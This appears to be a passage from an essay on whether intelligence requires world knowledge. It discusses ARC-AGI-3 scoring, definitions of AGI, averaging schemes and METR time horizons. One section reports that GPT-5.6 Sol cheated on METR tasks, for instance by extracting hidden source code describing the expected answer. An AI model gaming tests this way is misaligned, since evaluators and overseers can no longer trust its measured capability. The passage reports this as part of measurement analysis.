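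According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a level is the square of the ratio between the human baseline number of actions and the number the AI took. If a typical human player needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline gives 25%, and no level can score more than 115%. A low score can therefore mean that the AI failed to finish levels or that it used too many actions to finish them. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%.

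Humans can solve every environment in the test. The best AI score at the release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). That figure comes from a rescoring in April. In the original results, reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%.

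The Decoder also describes a case in which a model's skill came from human preparation. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With a harness that people had built by hand for one known environment, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in that environment, but it scored 0% in an unfamiliar one.

By September 2026 the results were very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

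Later models did better still on the Standard harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on results that the foundation announced in December, gives these figures:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between the harnesses seems to come mostly from memory, since a system that works out a rule and then loses it has to work it out again. When ARC Prize ran Astra at low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar result with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved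 all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The two versions of the AD 600 genius, one of which forgets everything between sessions, differ in much the same way.

Chollet does not think the Provider Adapter is another case of bought skill. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers. This seems right, since a better memory contains no information about any particular game. The Standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies.

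### Learning a game without knowing the world

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems learned to finish the games. The result is strong evidence that a machine can learn an unfamiliar task quickly without prior knowledge of that task. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could do so without knowing anything about the world, because OpenAI had trained Astra on a vast amount of data before it played any of these games.

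Counting actions measures only the experience a player gains during the test. Chollet's formula also divides by the relevant information the player already had. We can treat Astra's training as the trained model's prior or as the learning algorithm's experience, and in both cases it belongs in the denominator. Nobody knows how large that number should be. People also bring prior experience to the test, including years of seeing and handling objects and, for many, a lot of practice with video games. But Chollet's warning about systems with more extensive priors seems to apply to any large language model.

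Some of Astra's methods did draw on things it had learned. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its notes in a compact algebraic shorthand, with symbols for objects, positions and sequences of moves. A system that had never encountered algebra or computer code would be unlikely to do this. But algebra is not world knowledge, so the shorthand does not show that Astra needed facts about our world.

A more direct worry is that a system may have practiced on similar games. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and the model scored 30.2% on the benchmark in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with the model's performance on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden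 rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. This pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having learned a genre of puzzles, but it does not prove that Anthropic trained it on them.

A better test of ignorant learners would use programs that know almost nothing. A few exist for the older grid puzzles. CompressARC, which trains a small network on a single puzzle and uses no outside data, solves roughly 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network. It uses core knowledge to guide a search for short programs that reproduce the examples, and scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

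These programs can solve some new problems with hardly any world knowledge, but they score far below the 97.5% and 90.4% that Opus 5 reached on the same two tests. Opus 5 has far more computing power as well as far more knowledge, so we cannot tell from the gap how much the knowledge contributed. The games are also simpler than the world. ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

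### Learning to do a task and doing it

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) divide definitions of AGI into those that require an AI to do tasks straight away and those that require it to learn them. They prefer the second kind because measuring how fast a system adapts to a new task is easier than testing its performance on an ever-growing list of tasks. They propose a goal called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at anything humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond us. They do not specify what makes a task useful.

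SAI is close to Chollet's definition because both identify intelligence with learning, but they treat knowledge very differently. Chollet gives a system less credit for learning that relies on relevant priors. Goldfeder and colleagues measure speed alone, and they infer that an adaptable system needs strong assumptions about the world. They suggest that it could acquire general knowledge through self-supervised learning, in which a system finds structure in unlabelled data, and that it should use a world model to simulate the results of its actions. In the example of the new disease, the doctor needs less experience than the genius and would probably adapt faster. The doctor would therefore rank higher on speed, while the genius would rank higher under Chollet's definition. The genius could still qualify as an SAI, because an SAI only has to be able to adapt, but its ignorance would slow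 it down and lower its score.

Goldfeder and colleagues also object to calling human intelligence general. In their view, people are specialists in the tasks that mattered to our ancestors' survival. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays far worse than an ordinary modern chess program, and he seems good only because other humans are worse. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly to LeCun's claims on this subject in December 2025, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

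According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis held that the brain is general in the sense that, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite time, memory and attention, so we can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots.

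Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn eventually, his opponents about what it can learn with the resources it has. If intelligence is speed of learning, his opponents have the better argument, because a learner that needs a million years to master chemistry is not intelligent by that standard, however much else it could master later. But this shows that human intelligence is not general only if "general" means able to handle a large share of all possible tasks. People who call each other's intelligence general seldom mean that, so this part of the dispute seems to be about what the word means.

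In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described superintelligence as an eager learner that knows little. This is probably the plainest statement of the view that a system can be superintelligent before it learns how to do its job.

### A learner that has learned nothing

An obvious objection is that a fast learner can do nothing until it has learned something. Before then it could not treat a patient or hold a conversation, and "superintelligent" seems an odd word for a system less useful than a pocket calculator.

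Someone who defines intelligence as speed of learning can reply that intelligence is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it. Likewise, a learner is intelligent before its first lesson because it would learn quickly if somebody taught it. Chollet's framework supports this reply. It attributes skill to the program that a learning system produces and intelligence to the system itself, so the system could be intelligent before it has produced any program.

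In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that everything we ordinarily mean by intelligence consists in acquiring skills efficiently, but agrees that doing so is a manifestation of intelligence. This seems reasonable. The reply about dispositions shows that "superintelligent but ignorant" is not a contradiction, but it does not show that "intelligent" just means "fast at learning".

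The reply also works only if the system learns fast. A newborn who will win a Nobel Prize in physics has a disposition to become a great physicist, but it takes decades of schooling to bring out, and most people would call the baby promising at most. An ignorant system would have to learn far faster than that to count as superintelligent, and it would still need something to learn from.

Testing how quickly an ignorant system learns is also difficult in practice, because we have to teach it something, which makes it less ignorant. Chollet avoids this problem in theory by assuming that the system returns to its built-in priors before each new task. With software, engineers can do this in practice by teaching one copy of the system and leaving another untouched.

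## Knowledge as part of intelligence

Suppose engineers send one copy of a fast learner through medical school and leave the other untaught. If intelligence is speed of learning, the two copies are equally intelligent. Someone who thinks knowledge is part of intelligence will say that only the educated copy is intelligent, and that the other merely has the potential to be. On this view, a system that knew almost nothing about the world could not be superintelligent.

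The best argument that knowledge is part of intelligence is that almost everything that makes an adult seem intelligent is learned, such as speaking, counting, reading a map or checking a rumour. Without this learning, an adult couldn't do anything we would normally call intelligent. The word "intelligence" therefore seems to refer mostly to learned content, and a mind without any would not be intelligent in a sense that matters.

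### The knowledge principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, made a similar claim about computer programs. Their knowledge principle holds that a system performs a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge about that task. General methods are not enough, because working something out again takes much more effort than remembering it. For example, most people know about electricity without having repeated Franklin's kite experiment.

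Their main example is Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum helped to build, which works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For a compound with the formula C20H43N, the number of possible structures fell as the program received more knowledge:

| Knowledge added | Structures still possible |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
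| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

First principles removed only about 16% of the structures remaining at that stage, while the NMR rules removed all but one. Lenat and Feigenbaum remark that a computer with 43 million processors could have searched blindly just as fast, but that in 1965 it was easier to ask chemists. A superintelligence might have abundant computing power, but to tell which of the 43 million structures is in the test tube, it would still need a measurement and some knowledge of how a molecule's structure affects that measurement.

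Understanding ordinary language also requires knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum give the example "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York." Grammatically, the statue could be what was flying, but readers rule this out because they know about statues and air travel. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimate that writers rely on hundreds of thousands of such shared facts, perhaps a few million. The AD 600 genius would know that statues don't fly, but wouldn't know how the speaker could have been flying either.

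However, they also think that many useful tasks are so narrow that a program could become competent with only 50 to 1,000 if-then rules, and that as many rules again would bring it much of the way to the level of the best experts. If the genius learned very fast, it might absorb a thousand rules in an afternoon. It would need far more to cope with unfamiliar situations, which people handle by drawing on general knowledge and on analogies with distant subjects. For example, a program that knows only about skin diseases might conclude that an old car with reddish spots has measles.

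Lenat and Feigenbaum define intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly among an immense number of possibilities. According to their knowledge principle, that power comes from knowledge, but knowledge is not part of the definition. If they are right, we have a reason to doubt that anyone could build a superintelligence that knew very little, but the idea of one would still be coherent. Their evidence also comes from programs with rather simple methods of reasoning, so it shows how much knowledge helps a weak reasoner. Nobody at the time had a very strong reasoner for comparison.

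They also proposed a bolder hypothesis, "Knowledge is All There Is", that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated control method still unknown in 1987. They argue that reasoning strategies are themselves knowledge. If so, a system with no knowledge of any kind could not reason. But strategies such as deduction are not world knowledge, since they would work equally well if the facts about the world were different, so a system could have all of them and still be ignorant of our world.

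Hanson took a similar position in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly powerful AI might arrive. Yudkowsky expected powerful AI to come mostly from a few deep insights into the design of minds. Hanson expected a mind's power to come from many separate pieces of content, each of little importance alone, and he admired Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. If Hanson was right, a brilliantly designed system without content would lack most of what makes minds capable. Later events support each of them a little. Cyc never became generally intelligent, while language models became far more capable by using a general learning method to absorb enormous amounts of content.

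Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, two years before he defined intelligence as efficient learning, that intelligence is situational. He wrote that a brain is useful only together with a suitable body, environment and culture, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. This is a good reason to doubt that a better brain alone would make someone vastly more capable, but a weaker reason to identify intelligence with knowledge. A newly hatched octopus has had no education either, and it survives because its nervous system suits its body, so the human brain in Chollet's example mainly lacks the right prior.

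### A feral child with an IQ of 200

Another argument concerns a feral child with an IQ of 200 who grows up without human contact. The child would not invent Hindu-Arabic numerals, a language or even a hand axe, and its achievements would hardly exceed a chimpanzee's. Similarly, a language model is useless before training, however capable it becomes afterwards.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarizes the psychologist and anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human intelligence is distinguished by our ability to copy each other accurately, which allows knowledge to accumulate over generations. On this view, the unit that adapts intelligently is a "collective brain" of many people, and an isolated individual has only a small part of it.

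Intelligence processes knowledge but doesn't seem to require any particular fact. Einstein could not have discovered general relativity if he had been born a thousand years earlier, but he would still have been intelligent, because he would have thought well about whatever his contemporaries knew. It doesn't follow that he could have done without facts altogether. A builder needs no particular brick to make a brick wall, but still needs bricks. This is therefore a better argument for the intelligence of a genius limited to the knowledge of AD 600 than for that of a mind with no facts.

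The feral child also lacks much more than world knowledge. Even if the child's case shows that a human mind needs a culture, the AD 600 genius already has one, including a language and a civilization's stock of tools. By hypothesis, the genius also reasons well enough to devise better notation by itself. A mind could in principle invent numerals, which are a tool for doing mathematics, without learning anything about our world, whereas a hand axe depends on how stone breaks, which could have been otherwise.

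It is also strange to attribute an IQ of 200 to a child who cannot understand the instructions for an IQ test. The number can only mean that the child would have scored 200 after an ordinary upbringing, or has the kind of brain that usually leads to such a score. The argument therefore relies on the concept of intelligence as potential, which it is meant to discredit. A defender can answer that this potential exists but is of little use until somebody educates the child. That answer is a judgment about which concept of intelligence is more useful, and it does not show that intelligence as potential is incoherent.

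Finally, people may need culture only because each person's life is short and memory is limited. Bakshi points out that human intelligence is the only general intelligence we can study, so we have to separate what any general intelligence would need from what people merely happen to have. The feral child can't help us do this, because the case is evidence only about humans.

### Present and potential performance

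Many definitions of advanced AI mention performance but not knowledge. But a system usually has to know things to perform well, so these definitions cover knowledge indirectly.

The best-known definition of superintelligence is from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Exceeds" is in the present tense, and "performance" normally means how well someone does something, not how well they might learn to do it. Read this way, the definition excludes the AD 600 genius on its first day. An earlier definition by Bostrom, from the 1990s, mentions general wisdom and social skills, which also seem to require a good deal of knowledge about people.

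But "performance" has to include what a system could do if asked, as well as what it is doing at the moment. Otherwise a superintelligence would stop being one whenever somebody switched it off. "Could" is ambiguous here, as Aristotle noticed. A sleeping doctor could treat a fever once she woke up, and a bright school-leaver could treat one after going to medical school, but ordinary usage credits only the doctor with the ability. The distinction is less clear for a system that learns quickly, because a system that needs ten minutes with a textbook before it can treat the patient is not so different from a doctor who looks up the dose.

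A generous reading of Bostrom's definition would therefore count what a system could do after some preparation. The preparation needs a time limit, though, because without one people would already count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues note that humans could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and then asking it to do the task.

To avoid this result, Genewein and colleagues set a specific standard for artificial superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. It must do this on virtually all tasks that interest humans, and it should need at most about a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, the system would have about one year to outperform 200,000 person-years of work.

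A knowledge-poor system fails this test at first, because the experts start with modern educations, but it could still pass if it learns during that year. A genius that mastered chemistry in a month would have eleven months left for the problem. Genewein and colleagues specify what the humans may use but not what the machine may read, which greatly affects the result. A genius might meet the standard with a modern library, but without one it would have to rediscover most of modern science before it could start.

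They also consider, and reject, a definition on which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans would make practically no difference to its performance. The AD 600 genius would clearly fail this test, because the humans could immediately improve its medicine by telling it about germs. They suggest that a system that matched human experts in a broad range of subjects, but surpassed them in none, would arguably be superintelligent in a weaker sense. No human is an expert in everything, so such a system would owe its superiority to the breadth of what it had learned. By this weaker standard, knowledge could be enough without superhuman reasoning.

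Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI in 2023. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that the scale separates depth (how well a system performs) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can handle). An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at least the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

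The genius would probably be a Superhuman narrow AI, since it beats everyone at mathematics and puzzles, but at most an Emerging AGI, because it would do so badly at law, medicine and programming. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks, so it would get some credit for its potential. But that is one kind of task among many, and the genius could reach a higher general level only by learning the others.

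OpenAI's definition of AGI puts more weight on what a system can already do. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes the company's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Employers pay for work that someone can do now or after a little training. The genius would qualify for few jobs in its first week, so by this definition it would not yet be AGI, let alone superintelligent.

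### Ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* makes it possible to calculate how much a lack of knowledge should cost. Its lead author is Dan Hendrycks, and it turns the standard of a well-educated adult into a score from 0% to 100%. Only 100% signifies AGI. There are ten domains, each worth 10%:

- general knowledge
- literacy, which covers reading and writing
- mathematics, from arithmetic to calculus
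- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory, which holds information while the system is using it
- long-term memory storage, which is the ability to retain new information
- retrieval of what is already in long-term memory
- vision
- hearing
- speed at simple tasks

General knowledge covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, which count for 2% each. The sample questions include what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete and who the president of the United States is.

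A perfect reasoner that got full marks in nine domains and nothing for general knowledge would score 90%, but a system without world knowledge would probably lose marks in other domains too. English spelling is a fact about our world that could have been different, so the reasoner should probably lose the 10% for reading and writing. Long-term memory retrieval includes tasks such as listing the uses of a pencil, so it may lose those marks as well. That would leave 70%, still well above the 57% scored by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

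The true figure could be somewhat lower or higher than 70%. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that understanding other people's mental states and recognizing images both draw on general knowledge, so the reasoner might lose marks for reasoning and vision. But it could also earn some of the 10 percentage points for retrieval, because 4 of them are for not making things up. One trick question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place. A system that had never heard of Napoleon could truthfully answer that it didn't know.

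The AD 600 genius should do better than the reasoner with no facts. Suppose it has been taught modern English and gets full marks for common sense but none for the rest of general knowledge. If it is perfect elsewhere, it scores 92%. That is below both 100% and the 95% threshold that Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, has used in a forecast. According to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* (in Korean), he put the chance of a model scoring at least 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

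This framework cannot show whether the genius is superintelligent in other respects, because the score in each domain stops at the level of a highly proficient adult. A perfect reasoner would get the same 10% for reasoning as a very capable human. The equal weights favour breadth, and the paper acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. If general knowledge were worth half the total, a perfect reasoner that lacked only general knowledge would score 50% instead of 90%.

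### Combining the scores

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the ten scores together, because this allows a strength in one domain to make up for a complete failure in another. Human abilities depend on each other, and the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages that contains the ordinary one:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

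Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, n is the number of domains, and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, which *A Definition of AGI* uses. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. If a system scores 100 in one domain and 25 in another, these means are 62.5, 50 and 40.

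A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001. On a scale from 0 to 1, the perfect reasoner that lacks only general knowledge then scores (0.000001)^(1/10), or about 25%. Fourati considers the harmonic mean too harsh and the arithmetic mean too lenient, and recommends averaging M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The table applies all these methods to the imaginary systems and gives Fourati's results for GPT-5, which start from 58% instead of 57%.

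| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect except for general knowledge | 90% | 25% | 38% |
| Perfect except for general knowledge, literacy and retrieval | 70% | 1.6% | 22% |
| AD 600 genius with common sense and modern English | 92% | 85% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

The choice of average can reverse a ranking. The reasoner without knowledge, literacy or retrieval scores higher than GPT-5 on the arithmetic mean, far lower on the geometric mean and slightly lower on Fourati's preferred measure. Whether such a system seems close to general intelligence therefore depends largely on how much we let its reasoning compensate for its lack of knowledge.

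The stricter averages are also much higher for the AD 600 genius than for a system with no knowledge. Two percentage points for common sense raise the geometric mean from 25% to 85%. If Fourati's approach is right, it gives a strong reason to deny that a mind with no facts is generally intelligent, but only a weak reason to deny that a mind with outdated facts is.

The 25% figure means little by itself, however. It would be 50% with a floor of one thousandth and zero with no floor, and nothing about intelligence determines which floor to use. It would be 16% if full marks counted as 100 and the floor stayed at one millionth. The general argument about bottlenecks does not depend on these numbers, but it does depend on whether the system can remove the bottleneck, because ignorance limits a system much less if it can learn what it needs before it has to act.

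### Ignorance and amnesia

GPT-5 has almost the opposite problem from the genius. It gets 9 of the 10 percentage points for general knowledge but none of the 10 for long-term memory storage, because its training ends before people use it and it retains nothing between sessions. *A Definition of AGI* compares this to amnesia and says that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on storage would still be severely limited.

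In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so these totals are weak evidence about the best current models. A lack of knowledge does not seem to hold such models back. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports human-style tests of six generations of Google's Gemini models. Adding harder questions lowered the scores on the other subtests but barely changed those for semantic knowledge, which were already nearly perfect.

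People might try to help both kinds of system by giving them a search engine. Cotton-Barratt would count anything the genius could look up as part of its crystallized knowledge. *A Definition of AGI* treats search as a workaround that hides a weakness, because looking a fact up is different from remembering it, and a database contains no record of the system's own experiences. On this stricter view, the genius, if given a library, would become knowledgeable only once it had read and remembered the books.

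We also can't be sure what a knowledge test measures in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a test that has long worked well on humans may not measure the same property in an AI system. Children in the same classroom hear roughly the same words, so a large vocabulary is some evidence that a child learns easily. But a language model's large vocabulary may mainly reflect how much text it was trained on. If we value knowledge in people partly because it shows how well they learn, that reason is weaker for machines, though we may still want machines that know things.

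Counting knowledge as one of ten domains creates a further difficulty, because systems with very different abilities can get the same score. Suppose two systems are perfect except that one has no general knowledge and the other cannot store new memories. Both score 90% on the arithmetic mean and 25% on the geometric mean, and any other average that weights the domains equally also gives them equal scores. With a library and a year to read it, the first system could reach 100%, while the second would still be at 90%. But the second would be the better choice for a hospital that needed a doctor tonight.

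## Stating capability as performance on tasks

People who want to stop using the word "intelligence" would replace "superintelligent" with task-based claims, which name a task, the conditions and a standard of success. For example, a hospital that needs a doctor can choose between two systems without giving either an overall score if it knows how often each one treats common emergencies correctly, with what equipment and supervision, and how that compares with its own staff.

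People can check claims about how a system performs on specific tasks. If two people disagree about whether a system can diagnose 180 of 200 written cases without the internet, they can run the test, whereas they may never find an observation that settles whether the system is superintelligent. They can also give the same test to another system, or to a person, and compare the results. A hospital or a regulator can decide in advance what it will do if the system passes.

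Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should measure how broadly a model performs and stop looking for an inner trait that explains its performance. They imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three sports. Another assumes that handball and badminton are representative and ends up with a robot that can't play polo. The third tries to build in an "athletic intelligence" that would produce skill at every sport, but no single trait can meet the sports' incompatible demands. The example shows that one can aim for breadth without believing in a common trait, but it doesn't show that no such trait exists, because it assumes that the sports conflict.

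Measuring breadth turns out to be difficult too. As with the ten-domain scores, two very different systems can have the same average, since one may fail only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty and define generality as 1/S, where

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh.

Here ψ(h) is the system's success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks at which it succeeds. A small S means the successes are close together in difficulty. But the formula by itself favours weak systems. If a system solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing harder, S² is H³/12, so a system that stops at difficulty 1 has a generality of about 3.5, and one that stops at difficulty 10 has about 0.11. The measure therefore makes sense only for systems that have been shown separately to have similar ability.

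### Safety thresholds

AI developers already use task-based claims to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has levels called High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

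Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as teams with expert support, to produce new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

None of these definitions refers to intelligence, and a model can be above one threshold and below another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. A single rating of the model's intelligence would have been less useful for choosing safeguards.

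Words like "significantly" leave room for argument, and a numerical threshold can too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to check. After 11 weeks METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

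In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Whether it has may depend on how much of the speedup counts. If the speed of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the original speed, just short of the threshold of two years of progress in one. If the whole increase counts, Anthropic has reached the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders also have to take much of this on trust.

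### Time horizons

METR also produces one of the best-known task-based measures, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes.

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them. The human experts have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, but they don't know the project beforehand, so they resemble new employees more than established ones. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve gives a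 50% chance of success.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

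A model's horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. Saying that a model "has a horizon of four hours" without naming the tasks is therefore much the same mistake as saying that it is superintelligent.

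### Problems with the tests

Even a carefully specified test can give very different answers. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

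| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | no interval given |

The three estimates range from about a day and a half of human work to more than six working weeks. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three estimates robust. A company that wants its software written should count cheating as failure, but someone who wants to know what the model could do to a computer system might regard the break-in as a demonstration of skill. Anyone who describes capability as performance on tasks therefore has to specify which methods are allowed.

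The graders can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model has to repair real programs, and automatic tests decide whether it has succeeded. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. A flawless programmer whose work failed all 82 would score at most 83.6% on the full set. A higher score could be a sign that a system had seen the expected solutions before.

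Time horizons also depend on how long humans take to complete the tasks, which is hard to measure. According to METR's note, most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR relies on estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, it also revised the human times for 26 of them. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. In its note, METR advises readers to take this interval seriously and to ignore small differences between models.

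Automatic grading also affects which tasks get into the test. Developers can train models on anything that a computer can grade, so models tend to be better at these tasks than at the rest of a job. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

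Even a flawless test contains a finite number of tasks. METR's note estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 very different tasks of each length. A system that fails one time in a hundred has roughly a 5% chance of passing 300 such tasks in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This calculation applies to a new task only if that task resembles the ones in the test.

### The case for a general ability

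People who want to keep a general concept of intelligence can reply that we often need to make claims about tasks nobody has set. A government preparing for the AI systems of 2030 cannot test them, and an employer can't list every problem a new assistant will face. We have to assume that something carries over from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones if we want to use performance on the first to predict performance on the second.

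METR itself reasoned this way about GPT-5.6 Sol. It rejected all three horizons but still concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Inferences like this often work because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organization Epoch AI, summarizes this pattern in one number for each model. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit the known results according to the formula

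predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

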